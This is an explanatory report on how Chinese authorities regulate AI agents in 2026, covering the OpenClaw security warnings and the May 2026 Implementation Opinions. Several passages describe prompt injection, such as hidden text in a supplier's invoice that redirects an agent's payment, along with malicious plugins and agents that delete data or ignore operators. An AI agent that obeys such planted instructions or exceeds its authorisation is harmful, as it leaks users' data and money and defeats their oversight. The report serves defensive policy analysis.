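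MIIT's emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology defines an incident more widely, including harm to the lawful rights of individuals or organisations as well as to national security or the public interest. But someone must still have altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally obtained or used data. The deleted photographs would probably meet that test if the plan covered the service, but the steel order would not.

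### Agents used only inside a company

Article 2 of the generative AI measures excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank whose agent summarises files for its own loan officers needs no security assessment or algorithm filing under the measures, and does not have to retrain the agent after unlawful output under Article 14. The labelling measures generally do not apply either, because they depend on the same definition of a service.

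The exemption removes the bank's duties about AI content, but the bank is still a network operator. It must monitor its network, keep logs for six months, maintain an emergency plan and report serious incidents. The Personal Information Protection Law still protects its employees and customers, and financial regulators have their own rules. For an internal agent with wide permissions, these network and data duties matter more than the duties about AI content.

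The exemption in Article 2 is harder to apply when an internal agent communicates with outsiders. If a loan officer reads the agent's draft letter, edits it and sends it, the bank is using a tool. If the bank puts the same agent on its website to answer anyone's questions, it is offering a public service. An agent that answers customers' emails with nobody checking falls between these cases. The wording of Article 2 supports either reading, because the customers never asked for an AI service but are still members of the public receiving generated text. A bank that wants to rely on the exemption would be safer having a person check each reply before it goes out.

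### Changes under way

On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a new draft revision of the 2000 Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services and invited comments until 2 August. The existing measures are a State Council administrative regulation, so the final version could support heavier penalties than the CAC's own rules on generative AI. According to Yicai (2026), the draft has 94 articles in six chapters, including a separate part on "intelligent information services", meaning internet information services that use AI.

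Article 8 of the draft revision would require anyone offering an internet information service to get approval from the telecom authority first. Article 18 would require providers to have systems for managing accounts, patrolling public content and responding to emergencies, with enough qualified staff for the size of the service. Article 22 would require them to take measures to prevent, detect and stop criminal use of their services, to keep records, and to report such use.

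The AI part deals mostly with content. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reported that providers would have to manage generated content by technical or human means and label it, and that nobody could maliciously remove or forge the labels. Providers also could not use algorithms to manipulate rankings or evade supervision. Yicai lists two further points that matter more for agents. Providers could not force people to use an intelligent service, so a ticket seller might have to keep an ordinary booking page beside its agent. The draft would also strengthen the response to "relatively large" AI safety risks, which is the part closest to the Politburo's demand for warning and emergency response. Yicai's summary gives no threshold for such a risk.

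Wang Limei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that internet information services had already expanded to include apps and agents. If so, a public agent service would need approval like any website. The term would not fit well for an agent that controls a machine without providing information to anyone. The draft imposes no duties until the State Council adopts a final text.

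A policy draft that the National Data Administration published for comment on 26 November 2026 also addresses liability. According to Yicai (2026), AI companies would have to prevent unlawful output and infringements of privacy, copyright and trade secrets, set up an emergency response mechanism, and handle complaints promptly. A company that had complied with the law and taken reasonable measures could cite this to argue for reduced liability or none. Even as a non-binding opinion, the document may influence how officials judge a company that tried to prevent the harm.

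A national AI law is further off. IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised faster work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law" at a press conference on 31 July. After another NDRC press conference on 3 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation.

Scholars have been quicker to draft AI laws, though none of their drafts is binding. In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that proposed a national AI authority and a list of risky activities that would need a permit. DigiChina published an English translation organised by Concordia AI. In March 2024 a group of legal scholars that included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law published a rival draft with special duties for "critical AI", such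 as systems in critical infrastructure. Caixin also lists a Zhejiang University version among the keywords of its November report. The first two drafts would apply their strictest duties to different agents. The 2023 model would require a permit if the agent's activity was on the list, while the special duties in the 2024 draft would be based mainly on where the system was used and how much depended on it.

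## OpenClaw in early 2026: official warnings about a widely used agent

In early 2026 Chinese officials had to use existing laws to deal with OpenClaw, the "lobster" agent that Chen Yixin singled out later in the year. OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone may download, run and alter it for free. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January. Chinese authorities issued at least six public warnings about it between 5 February and 22 March.

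### How OpenClaw spread and what access it needs

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and uses an outside language model rather than its own. According to China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026), it sends each request to the model, which breaks the task into steps and replies with instructions. OpenClaw then opens a browser, edits a file or calls another service, and returns the result to the model for the next step. It keeps working in the background while the user is away, and users can send it instructions through messaging apps such as WeChat and Feishu.

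China Briefing attributes OpenClaw's spread in China mainly to cheap access to models and competition among cloud companies. Cheap access matters because a single task can require many calls to a model. With some guidance, a person without technical training could install OpenClaw in under an hour. CGTN (2026) reported that by early February, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers on which customers could run it remotely.

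To work as intended, the agent needs to read and write local files, use outside services and install extensions. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, a notice from the college's IT office, adds access to passwords, browsing history and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. Security experts whom Bloomberg consulted worried most about the agent's combined ability to see private data, communicate with the outside world and read material from strangers. An instruction planted in that material could mislead the agent into sending the private data out.

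### Six public warnings

MIIT issued the first warning on 5 February through its vulnerability platform, the NVDB, which collects and publishes reports of security flaws. CGTN reported that the ministry found relatively high risks when users kept the default settings or configured the agent badly. An agent that runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can reach outside resources might leak data, exceed its authority or fall under an attacker's control. MIIT urged users to close unnecessary public access, check permissions and passwords, encrypt data and keep audit records. StratNews Global noted that the warning was not an outright ban.

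CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, which coordinates the response to cyberattacks, followed with its own alert on the evening of 10 March. Huanqiu's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026) reproduces the alert in full. CNCERT called OpenClaw's default security settings extremely fragile and named four risks: hidden instructions in web pages, misunderstood commands, malicious plugins and known software flaws. Even without an attacker, the agent might misunderstand a command and delete a user's emails or a company's production data. CNCERT also warned that a successful attack on a finance or energy company could paralyse entire business systems.

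CNCERT advised users to keep the agent's management interface off the public internet and to run the agent in a container, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access. It also recommended keeping full operation logs, protecting passwords, installing security patches promptly and using plugins only from trusted sources.

On 11 March, a date that Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) confirms, MIIT's platform published more detailed advice, the "six dos and six don'ts". Under the six headings, users should:

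- install the latest official version and avoid unofficial copies;
- keep the agent off the open internet wherever possible;
- grant only the permissions a task needs, and require a person to confirm important actions such as deleting files or sending data;
- inspect plugins before installing them;
- beware of unknown websites and documents, and disconnect the agent and reset passwords if anything looks suspicious;
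- repair flaws regularly, follow official alerts and never switch off detailed logging.

The full text, which People's Daily published, also sets out risks and precautions for four kinds of use:

| Use | Main risks | Advice specific to that use |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Compromised plugins; an attack that spreads through the internal network | A separate network segment; no unapproved agents; complete records for audits |
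| Software development and maintenance | Leaked system information; a hijacked device | A virtual machine or other isolated environment; no administrator rights; human approval for important operations |
| Personal assistant | Stolen personal information | Access only to necessary folders; encrypted storage for passwords and keys |
| Financial trading | Wrong trades; a stolen account | Human review; an emergency cut-off; monitoring of the whole process |

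The advice for trading comes closest to the full system of monitoring, warning and response. MIIT was concerned that an out-of-control agent could keep placing orders if there were no cut-off.

A deployer can follow both CNCERT's and MIIT's advice on updates, though the two can look contradictory. CNCERT told users to disable automatic updates, but it did so under the heading of plugins, where an automatic update could bring in malicious code unnoticed. MIIT told users to turn on automatic update reminders for the main program, and these reminders leave the decision to the user.

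On 12 March the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre warned manufacturers that OpenClaw, if installed on the computers that control production, might ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong ones, which could stop a production line, damage equipment or cause an accident. The centre advised factories to withhold system-level permissions as a rule, and to assess, approve and continuously monitor any exception. It also advised running the agent in a separate zone with no direct connection to the industrial control network. Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) contains the full text.

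The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published its warning on 13 March through the National Network and Information Security Information Centre. The centre posted it on its official WeChat account (Zhao, 2026). According to the text carried by CCTV News, the centre had counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations reachable over the internet worldwide, including about 23,000 in China. Of 3,016 plugins in the agent's main plugin market, 336 (about one in nine) contained malicious code. The centre also counted 82 recently disclosed flaws and rated 33 of them high-risk or worse. It recommended updates, stronger passwords and limiting the agent to an approved list of commands.

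The count of 23,000 covers the OpenClaw installations that the police could see from outside. These were potential targets, and a warning was most urgent for them. The count doesn't measure how many people in China used OpenClaw, because it leaves out installations that outsiders could not reach, and one person may run several.

On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued joint guidelines for individuals, businesses, cloud companies and developers. Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that individuals should run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, not on their everyday work computer, and keep sensitive personal data out of it. The guidelines also ask cloud companies to assess the security of their services and build in safeguards. This was a useful addition because a few large hosts can protect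 many customers who never read an alert.

All six texts are advisory, and none contains a penalty. MIIT and the industrial centre both repeatedly used the word "forbid" (禁止), but under headings that mean "suggestions".

### Restrictions in state bodies and subsidies from cities

Some state employees faced firmer limits. On 11 March Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reprints the full report, which relies on people who asked to remain anonymous. They described several kinds of notice:

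- Some banned certain employees, including staff at state-run banks, from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.
- Several told recipients to inform their superiors if they had already installed it, so that someone could check and possibly remove it.
- Others only required approval before use.

One person said that a ban also covered the families of military personnel.

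The report doesn't name the body that sent the notices. Bloomberg sent written questions to MIIT and to the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises, but neither replied immediately. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. The title of Tom's Hardware's article, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, is too sweeping, because some of the notices allowed use with approval. The article also mentions a separate warning from the central bank about AI in finance, which the South China Morning Post had reported.

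Bank employees must follow the notice if their employer forbids the software, and the bank can discipline anyone who doesn't. The bank would find it hard to ignore a notice from a supervising authority, whatever its legal form. But neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported a published rule behind the notices or a ban that applied to private companies.

Local governments were promoting the same software at the time. Bloomberg found that agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba and the AI developer Moonshot released their own versions, and the AI developer MiniMax launched an agent called MaxClaw in late February. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* records that Tencent announced three OpenClaw products in one day and that its shares rose nearly 7%.

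The two policies can be reconciled, because the notices limited who could install OpenClaw on sensitive office systems, while the subsidies rewarded companies for developing products. A start-up in Wuxi could satisfy both by selling a version with narrow permissions and reliable logs. But the Bloomberg report mentions no security condition on the subsidies, and without one a city could pay companies to spread products with the weak default settings that CNCERT had criticised.

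### How a warning reaches a deployer

The OpenClaw alerts show how early warning works. Private companies find many of the flaws. In early February, for example, the security firm Wiz discovered that Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, had exposed private data on thousands of people. MIIT prepared its March advice with agent providers, security companies and the operators of platforms that collect reports of flaws. The police centre relied on its own monitoring of the internet. Such monitoring can find exposed installations but cannot easily detect an agent that deletes the wrong file on a private laptop.

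The authorities then publish the warning on their websites and WeChat accounts, and state media repeat it. They can't write to every user, because nobody has to register an installation, so other organisations pass the warning on. In the checklist *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences explains how users can find out whether their agent is open to the network, and asks them to replace its keys and keep university passwords out of it. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* also warns about strangers who charge a fee to install OpenClaw and may leave malicious software behind. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* alerts customers who run the agent on the company's servers.

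The recipient's obligations come from the law, not from the alert. Suppose a small accounting firm in Chengdu runs OpenClaw on an office computer, and its manager reads the MIIT advice. The firm is a network operator, so Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law already requires it to deal promptly with security weaknesses. It could do so by closing public access, removing unnecessary permissions and installing the current version, or by deleting the agent. It may choose measures other than those MIIT suggested, but if it does nothing and clients' tax records leak, it will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A large enough leak would also start the reporting deadlines for cybersecurity incidents.

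The alerts do not require the firm to tell MIIT what it has done, so the authorities can learn only indirectly whether people are following the advice, for instance by counting exposed installations again. A private person who runs the agent at home should take the same precautions, but many of the statutory duties, such as appointing someone responsible for cybersecurity, make little sense outside an organisation.

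### Software that no provider runs

Chinese AI rules place most duties on the service provider. When a company offers a chatbot, the regulator can tell it to correct a fault, and one update protects every user. No such company runs an OpenClaw installation on a private computer. The person who installs it chooses the model, grants the permissions and gives the instructions, and so is both deployer and user.

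Several other parties each have partial control. The OpenClaw developers can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. A model company can cut off a customer's access, but it sees only the requests that reach its model and can't control the files on the customer's computer. A cloud company can warn its customers and suspend a dangerous server, but can't influence an agent running on a home laptop. Companies such as MiniMax that sell a packaged version are the easiest to regulate, because they offer a service under their own name and can be held to a provider's ordinary duties.

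The warnings could not fill this gap. Officials could not recall the software, force a repair on every machine or stop all installations at once, and they had no central log for reconstructing an accident. They also could not change the default settings, which the developers choose. Even OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, left the isolated environment for running untrusted code off by default.

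Some risk would remain even if everyone installed every update, because updates can fix known flaws but can't guarantee that the agent will interpret an ambiguous request correctly. Tighter permissions limit the damage, but they also make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to send messages or change files can't clear an inbox. The official advice to have a person confirm important actions is a reasonable compromise, as long as that person reads each request before approving it.

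Having a company behind the software does not always solve the problem. In July 2026 MIIT's platform warned that some versions of Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without consent. The platform urged users to check their systems at once and to uninstall or upgrade the tool, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that it had never authorised users in China to use Claude Code. Chinese developers had been reaching it through proxy services and other workarounds. As with OpenClaw, the people and companies using the agent had to protect themselves, and Alibaba told its employees that it would ban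 Claude Code.

By September the OpenClaw craze in China had faded, and the United States had more installations than China. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a Chinese technology outlet that attributed the decline largely to the software's difficulty and the high cost of model calls. The outlet did not credit the official warnings. The remaining installations may still be unsafe, because an owner who loses interest may leave an old version running with access to the same files and accounts.

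## The May 2026 Implementation Opinions on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, less than seven weeks after the last of the OpenClaw warnings, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. The warnings covered how to configure one program, while the Opinions apply to agents of every kind and address matters the warnings did not, such as which decisions an agent may make without asking and which uses regulators should control more tightly.

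The document has 38 numbered items, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. Four items deal with technology and standards, ten (items 5 to 14) with safety, nineteen with uses the government wants to promote, and five with building an industry. Item 2, on software tools, is in the technology part but directly concerns control of an agent.

### Three classes of decision

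Item 6 sorts the decisions that arise in an agent's work into three classes:

- decisions that only the user may take;
- decisions that the agent may take with the user's authorisation;
- decisions that the agent may take by itself.

The item calls for clear boundaries between the classes and a definition of the permissions each needs. When the agent decides by itself, the user keeps the right to know and to make the final decision. The agent must never exceed what the user has authorised.

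This differs from the permission settings on a computer, which determine only what a program can do. An agent may be able to make payments and still need its user's consent for each one. Geopolitechs compares the idea with European discussions of "meaningful human control" and lists the product features it could affect: placing orders, making payments, deleting files, writing to customers, submitting government forms and approving loans. Item 6 gives no examples. Regulators, standards bodies or companies still have to decide which actions belong in which class.

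### The classes applied to an office agent

Suppose a small architecture firm in Suzhou gives an agent access to its office manager's mailbox, its shared files and its online banking. The agent reads mail, drafts replies, deletes old files and pays invoices. A cautious reading of item 6 would sort these actions as follows:

| Action | Likely class | What item 6 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Left to the agent, once the manager has connected the mailbox | Whether reading is a "decision" at all; whether one permission covers every message |
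| Drafting a reply | Left to the agent | Whether the agent may also send routine replies |
| Deleting files | Needs the manager's authorisation | Whether a general instruction is enough; whether permanent deletion should stay with the manager |
| Paying an invoice | Needs authorisation, or stays with the manager above a certain sum | The sum; whether approval of a supplier covers its later invoices |

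The main difficulty is the scope of an authorisation, because Item 6 does not specify how precise one has to be. If the manager tells the agent to keep the shared folder tidy, and it deletes the early drafts of a contract that is later disputed in court, it has arguably followed its instructions. The firm could require approval for every file, but that would take the manager about as much work as tidying the folder. If one broad instruction covers everything, the second class hardly differs from the third.

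The manager's final say also has little effect once an action is irreversible. The law firm Reed Smith lists the irreversible deletion of correspondence with key clients among the losses agents may cause. To make the final say effective, the manager's firm could keep deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days and hold payments until the end of the afternoon. These precautions are sensible, but the Opinions do not require a waiting period or an undo function.

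It is also unclear who "the user" is. Item 6 refers only to the user, but an office has an employee, an employer and often an IT department that sets the permissions. The manager instructs the agent, but the money belongs to the firm, and its director may have limited the manager to payments of 10,000 yuan. Presumably the manager can't authorise the agent to spend more than that.

The right to know has a similar gap, since the manager could learn of the agent's actions from a request beforehand, a message afterwards or a line in a log. If an agent reported each of the 300 small steps it took in a day, nobody would read the report. Clients who write to the firm are not users of its agent, so item 6 gives them no right to know that the agent has read their mail. The Personal Information Protection Law protects them instead.

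The hardest case is a planted instruction, such as hidden text in a supplier's invoice that tells the agent to send the money to a new bank account. The manager authorised the agent to pay this supplier, and the payment is within the limit, but the manager never meant to pay a stranger. Whether the agent has exceeded its authorisation depends on whether one goes by the permission settings or the manager's intention. Going by intention protects users better, but software can check intention only indirectly.

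### Guardrails and traceable records

Under item 7, developers should build rules and "behavioral guardrails" into agents so that the agents act lawfully in public, private and specialised environments. A guardrail is usually a separate check between the model and its tools. When the Suzhou firm's agent proposes a payment, the guardrail checks the bank account against a list of known suppliers and the amount against the manager's limit. If either check fails, the payment is blocked, regardless of the model's output.

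That is much stronger than writing "never pay unknown accounts" in the agent's instructions, which a planted message might override. But a guardrail can catch only what its designers thought of. If a known supplier sent an invoice for the right amount but had never delivered the drawings, the invoice would pass both tests.

Item 7 also calls for exploring blockchain and related technologies to make an agent's behaviour verifiable and traceable in key uses. Each entry in a blockchain carries a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters a payment record, its hash changes and no longer matches the one built into the next entry. When several organisations hold copies, secretly rewriting the whole chain becomes very difficult.

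The method shows that nobody has changed a record since its creation, but not that the record was complete or true when it was made. If the agent's software logged the payment but not the hidden text that prompted it, the blockchain would preserve a log without its most important entry. For a small firm, ordinary logs that the agent cannot edit would provide most of the benefit. Reed Smith advises companies to log all agent actions and to keep a register of approved agents that lists each one's deployment details, the person responsible for it and the systems it can reach.

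### Detecting, blocking and recovering

Item 2 calls for tools that improve the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. At the Suzhou firm, for example, software might discover at 3 a.m. that the agent is deleting files from a folder it has never opened before. The software would intervene by pausing the task and asking the manager, and block the behaviour by withdrawing the agent's access to the folder so that it could not delete the files another way. Recovery would mean restoring the files from a backup and checking whether anything else had changed.

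The item mentions tools for detecting abnormal behaviour, such as the deletions at night, and tools for detecting adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to deceive a model. For example, an invoice might look normal to a person but contain small changes that make the model misread the amount.

Neither tool can work without a definition of "non-compliant", and item 2 has none. The term could cover actions that break the law, exceed the user's authorisation or merely violate an office policy. The item appears alongside frameworks and testing software in a passage about development kits. It calls for researchers and companies to create better tools, but deployers do not have to install them.

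Item 10 deals more with daily operation. It calls for better "regularized" mechanisms for identifying risks, giving early warning and intervening, which implies routine checks instead of a single review before launch. It also calls for people and machines to work together to review, intercept and block agents' actions. The stated aim is to prevent systemic risks. One example would be a fault that makes thousands of firms' agents pay the same fraudulent invoice. The item also covers deliberate misuse, including automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and online fraud.

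Joint review makes sense because a person cannot watch an agent all day, and software that examines every action may not recognise when an unusual one is legitimate. The software would normally check everything, stop what looks dangerous and pass doubtful cases to a person, who can make that judgement.

Beijing Tiantan Hospital already uses a simple form of joint review. It produces 400 to 500 head CT reports a day, and reading one scan takes a doctor 15 to 20 minutes. CCTV News reported in September 2026 that an agent now drafts each report in under a minute, with an overall accuracy of nearly 90%. Liu Ya'ou, the head of radiology, said doctors recheck the drafts and correct anything the agent missed or described badly.

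If the 90% applied to whole reports, the doctors would have to find and correct at least 40 to 50 faulty drafts a day. Reading every scan as slowly as before would take them 100 hours or more, so the agent saves time only if they review faster, and patients are safe only if the faster review still finds the errors. Item 10 sets no standard for how thorough a review must be, how many cases one person may handle or what training the reviewer needs.

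### Suppliers and the whole life cycle

Item 8 concerns the security of the agent itself. It calls for research on data protection, encryption, permission management and attack detection, and for exploring a system to evaluate agents' security. The dangers it lists include privacy leaks, loss of operational control and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

Under item 9, security standards should cover an agent's development, deployment, use and maintenance. This list leaves out retirement, although the abandoned OpenClaw installations showed that an agent may stay dangerous after its owner has lost interest. Security management should also be tighter where an agent connects to a model, calls an outside service through a programming interface, or uses an extension.

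The Suzhou firm's agent might depend on one such supplier for its model, another for a plugin that reads invoices, and a third for its connection to the bank. If the plugin's author sold it to someone who added code to copy every invoice, the firm's staff probably wouldn't notice. The malicious plugins in OpenClaw's main market show that the risk is real.

Item 9 therefore calls for exploring ways to share information and give early warning about such supply chains, and for publishing alerts promptly. For a warning to reach Suzhou in time, someone would have to discover the bad plugin, know which agents use it, and be able to contact the firms that run them. The item does not name an organisation to do this, set a deadline, or require a plugin's author to report a change of owner. The Cybersecurity Law already requires suppliers to report defects in their own products, but a warning system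 would also need reports about products made by others.

### Strict and light tiers

Item 11 divides agents by the field in which they work and the harm they could do. It describes two tiers:

| | Sensitive sectors and key industries | Lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The CAC and the regulator of the sector, which determine the permitted uses | Mainly companies, platforms and industry bodies |
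| Measures | Filing, testing and product recall | Self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and self-regulation |

In the strict tier, a company selling a diagnostic agent to hospitals might first have to register it with a regulator and submit it for testing. If regulators had not approved diagnosis as a use for agents, the company could not enter that market. In the light tier, a company would check its own agent against the rules. An app store might also refuse an agent that has no stop button. "Information reporting" could mean reporting accidents, product details or both, because item 11 does not specify what companies should report or to whom.

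The item doesn't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents close to finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. That guess is reasonable, but a single sector can include both harmless and dangerous tasks. Xinhua reports that in Wuhan's Qiaokou district, neighbourhood workers type in residents' requests, and an agent writes a standard reply, classifies the request and assigns it to someone. There is little risk when the agent passes on a complaint about a street lamp, but someone could die if it misclassified a report of a gas leak.

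The Suzhou agent is also hard to place in a tier. It does office work, one of the two examples of a low-risk field, but it also pays invoices. A regulator going by the field would leave it to self-assessment, while one going by the potential harm might want to test the payment function. Item 11 lists both criteria but doesn't rank them.

City governments have begun to work on the idea. By early September 2026 Beijing had issued ten measures to promote agents. Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) reported that one of them was to "explore" a tiered system of supervision, so the city was still looking for a method months after the national document appeared. But by October it had filed 259 large models and registered 195 AI products, and the phone assistants of Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao had also completed filing. The authorities had also acted against 2,337 accounts and 57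 apps in a campaign against abuses of AI applications.

Item 3 only supports drafting mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. They will bind companies once the authorities have issued them. Some English reports treat the strict tier as if it already existed. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported that high-risk sectors would face mandatory standards, filing and recalls. This may prove right as a forecast.

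Items 12 to 14 concern help and pressure from outside government. Item 12 promotes testing by independent organisations and mutual recognition of the results, which would mean a company need not repeat the same test for each customer. Under item 13, industry associations and large companies should write their own rules. People's Daily reported that twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline pledge in November.

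Item 14 proposes voluntary credit evaluation, a rating of how trustworthy a company is. Abuse of technology, pushing users into purchases, false advertising and hiding defects would count against a company and could lead to "lawful disciplinary actions". Because these actions must be lawful, an industry body can lower a rating or expel a member but cannot impose a fine without a legal basis. Since the scheme is voluntary, a company that wants to hide misconduct could stay out of it.

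### What recalling software could mean

In a recall, a manufacturer normally repairs, replaces or takes back a defective product. Chinese regulators have already extended recalls to software in cars. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 285,000 vehicles in China because drivers could switch on the cruise control by accident, and it fixed most of them with a remote update.

Item 11 mentions recall but does not specify what form it would take for an agent, define a defect, or settle who pays. The provider might have to install a corrected version for every customer, go back to an earlier model, or disable only one function, such as payments. In the worst case, it would have to shut the agent down and remove it from app stores.

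A provider that runs its agent in the cloud could do any of this within hours. If the software runs on customers' own computers, the provider would need their cooperation, and with a free program like OpenClaw there may be no company that regulators could order to act. If the defect is in the underlying model, a single recall could disable the products of hundreds of companies that have done nothing wrong.

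Deciding what counts as defective will also be difficult because an agent built on a language model, unlike a brake, makes some mistakes even when it works as designed. Regulators would need to set an acceptable error rate for each use or list the errors an agent must never make. Tiantan Hospital tolerates a draft that needs correcting because a doctor will read it, but the same error rate would be intolerable if the reports went straight to patients.

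Recalls can cause harm too. If regulators withdrew the hospital's agent overnight, its doctors would again have to report on 400 to 500 scans a day by themselves. A power company that uses an agent to help balance the grid might face greater difficulty. A recall also wouldn't reverse payments or emails that an agent had already sent. The provider of a faulty agent would still need the records described in item 7 to work out which of its past actions were wrong.

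### Nineteen uses and the drive for adoption

Half of the document's items describe what agents should do for the country. They cover nineteen uses in five groups:

| Group | Uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | 2 | Running experiments; writing and testing software |
| Industrial development | 5 | Scheduling factories; dispatching power; detecting credit card fraud |
| Consumption | 3 | Shopping and paying bills by phone; guiding tourists; customer service |
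| Public welfare | 4 | Grading homework; analysing medical images; helping job seekers; moderating online content |
| Social governance | 5 | Assisting with permits; drafting court documents; dispatching rescuers; planning cities; managing public tenders |

Many of these uses are in the fields that Geopolitechs expects regulators to treat most strictly. The Implementation Opinions thus encourage agents in hospitals, courts and banks while also calling for limits on them there. The two aims are compatible if the limits come first or the agents start with minor tasks. In medicine, the Opinions call for "gradually" introducing agents that talk to patients before a diagnosis or interpret their reports, but they call for better image analysis and diagnostic reasoning without that qualification.

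The remaining items support this expansion with app stores for agents, contests to solve particular problems, open-source projects and help for companies that sell abroad. The government also regards agents as strategically sensitive. China Policy notes that just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

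According to survey data cited by Xinhua, the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. These figures can't be compared directly with the national target of 70% by 2027, which also counts devices such as AI phones. The telecom manufacturer ZTE uses more than 80 agents at a base in Nanjing. One rearranges the warehouse at night for the next day's orders, which has cut the distance travelled to pick parts from over 400 kilometres a month to 160.

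Another of Xinhua's examples shows how easily an employee can become a developer. Wang Guoyin, who works for the dairy company Mengniu and had never learned to program, fed veterinary textbooks and years of experience into an agent made by Tencent. Farm workers now describe a sick cow to it and receive a treatment plan. Treatment used to take a day and a half to reach an animal on a single farm and now takes two hours. A rule that assumed a clear line between the company that builds an agent and the company that uses it would fit this case badly.

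Xinhua also cited a KPMG survey in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24% had earned a return on them. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID Research Institute, blamed the low returns on agents' unreliability in long tasks, which keeps them out of companies' core operations. If he is right, better safety would also help meet the adoption target, because companies won't give important work to agents they have to watch constantly.

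### Which items create duties now

The verbs in the document are the best guide to its effect. In Geopolitechs' translation they range from an invitation to experiment to a direct instruction:

| Wording | What it applies to | Effect on a company today |
|---|---|---|
| "Explore" | Blockchain records; a security evaluation system; supply-chain warnings; a registration platform for agents | None; officials and companies may run trials |
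| "Research", "study" | Security technology; testing methods | None; work for researchers |
| "Improve", "strengthen" | Routine risk identification; joint review; management of extensions | No measurable minimum |
| "Encourage", "guide", "support" | Self-regulation; credit evaluation; mandatory standards | Voluntary, or a task for other bodies |
| "Define", "ensure" | The three classes of decision; the user's final say | The clearest demand on product design, but without a penalty |
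| "Determine", "implement" | Permitted uses, filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | An instruction to regulators, which reaches companies through other rules |

English versions can make the text sound more like a statute than it is. Geopolitechs writes that efforts "shall adhere" to safety and controllability, while Sinocism has "we will adhere". The Chinese phrase, 坚持安全可控, means roughly "uphold safety and controllability" and has no subject and no word for "shall". Chinese laws usually express a duty with the word 应当, which doesn't appear in the passages that Sinocism prints in Chinese, including the basic principles and the item on blocking and recovery.

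None of the safety items creates a new duty for which a regulator could fine a company. Item 11 comes closest, but it still requires regulators to act "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". A hospital supplier has to file its agent if one of those rules or standards requires it. Global Law Experts, a legal website, describes the Opinions as "stipulating" that agents must meet strict security baselines. That wording reflects the drafters' ambition but overstates the document's legal force.

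The Opinions may still change how organisations behave. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners whose views China Policy summarises, thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the major platforms, which now have guidance for trials and wider use. A state-owned bank that buys an agent can write the three classes of decision into its contract, which would then bind the supplier. Wang expects legislation to follow, beginning with narrow laws on typical risks.

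### The claim that the Opinions took effect on 15 July

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, wrote in a note that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. Other publications make the same claim. Nair (2026), in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, counted the Opinions among "two binding regulations" that China activated that day. Enterprise DNA's *China Just Created the World's First AI Agent Rulebook* (2026) reported that three agencies had brought the Opinions into force on 15 July.

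The official text doesn't support this, as it contains no effective date or penalties. It ends with a passage on coordination among government agencies and a plan for indicators to measure how AI agents develop. Xinhua's report of 8 May on the government's English website calls the document "guidelines" and mentions no later date. In an interview that Geopolitechs translated in full, a reporter asked the Cyberspace Administration of China what would happen next. Its official spoke of supporting policies, coordination and monitoring, but gave no date.

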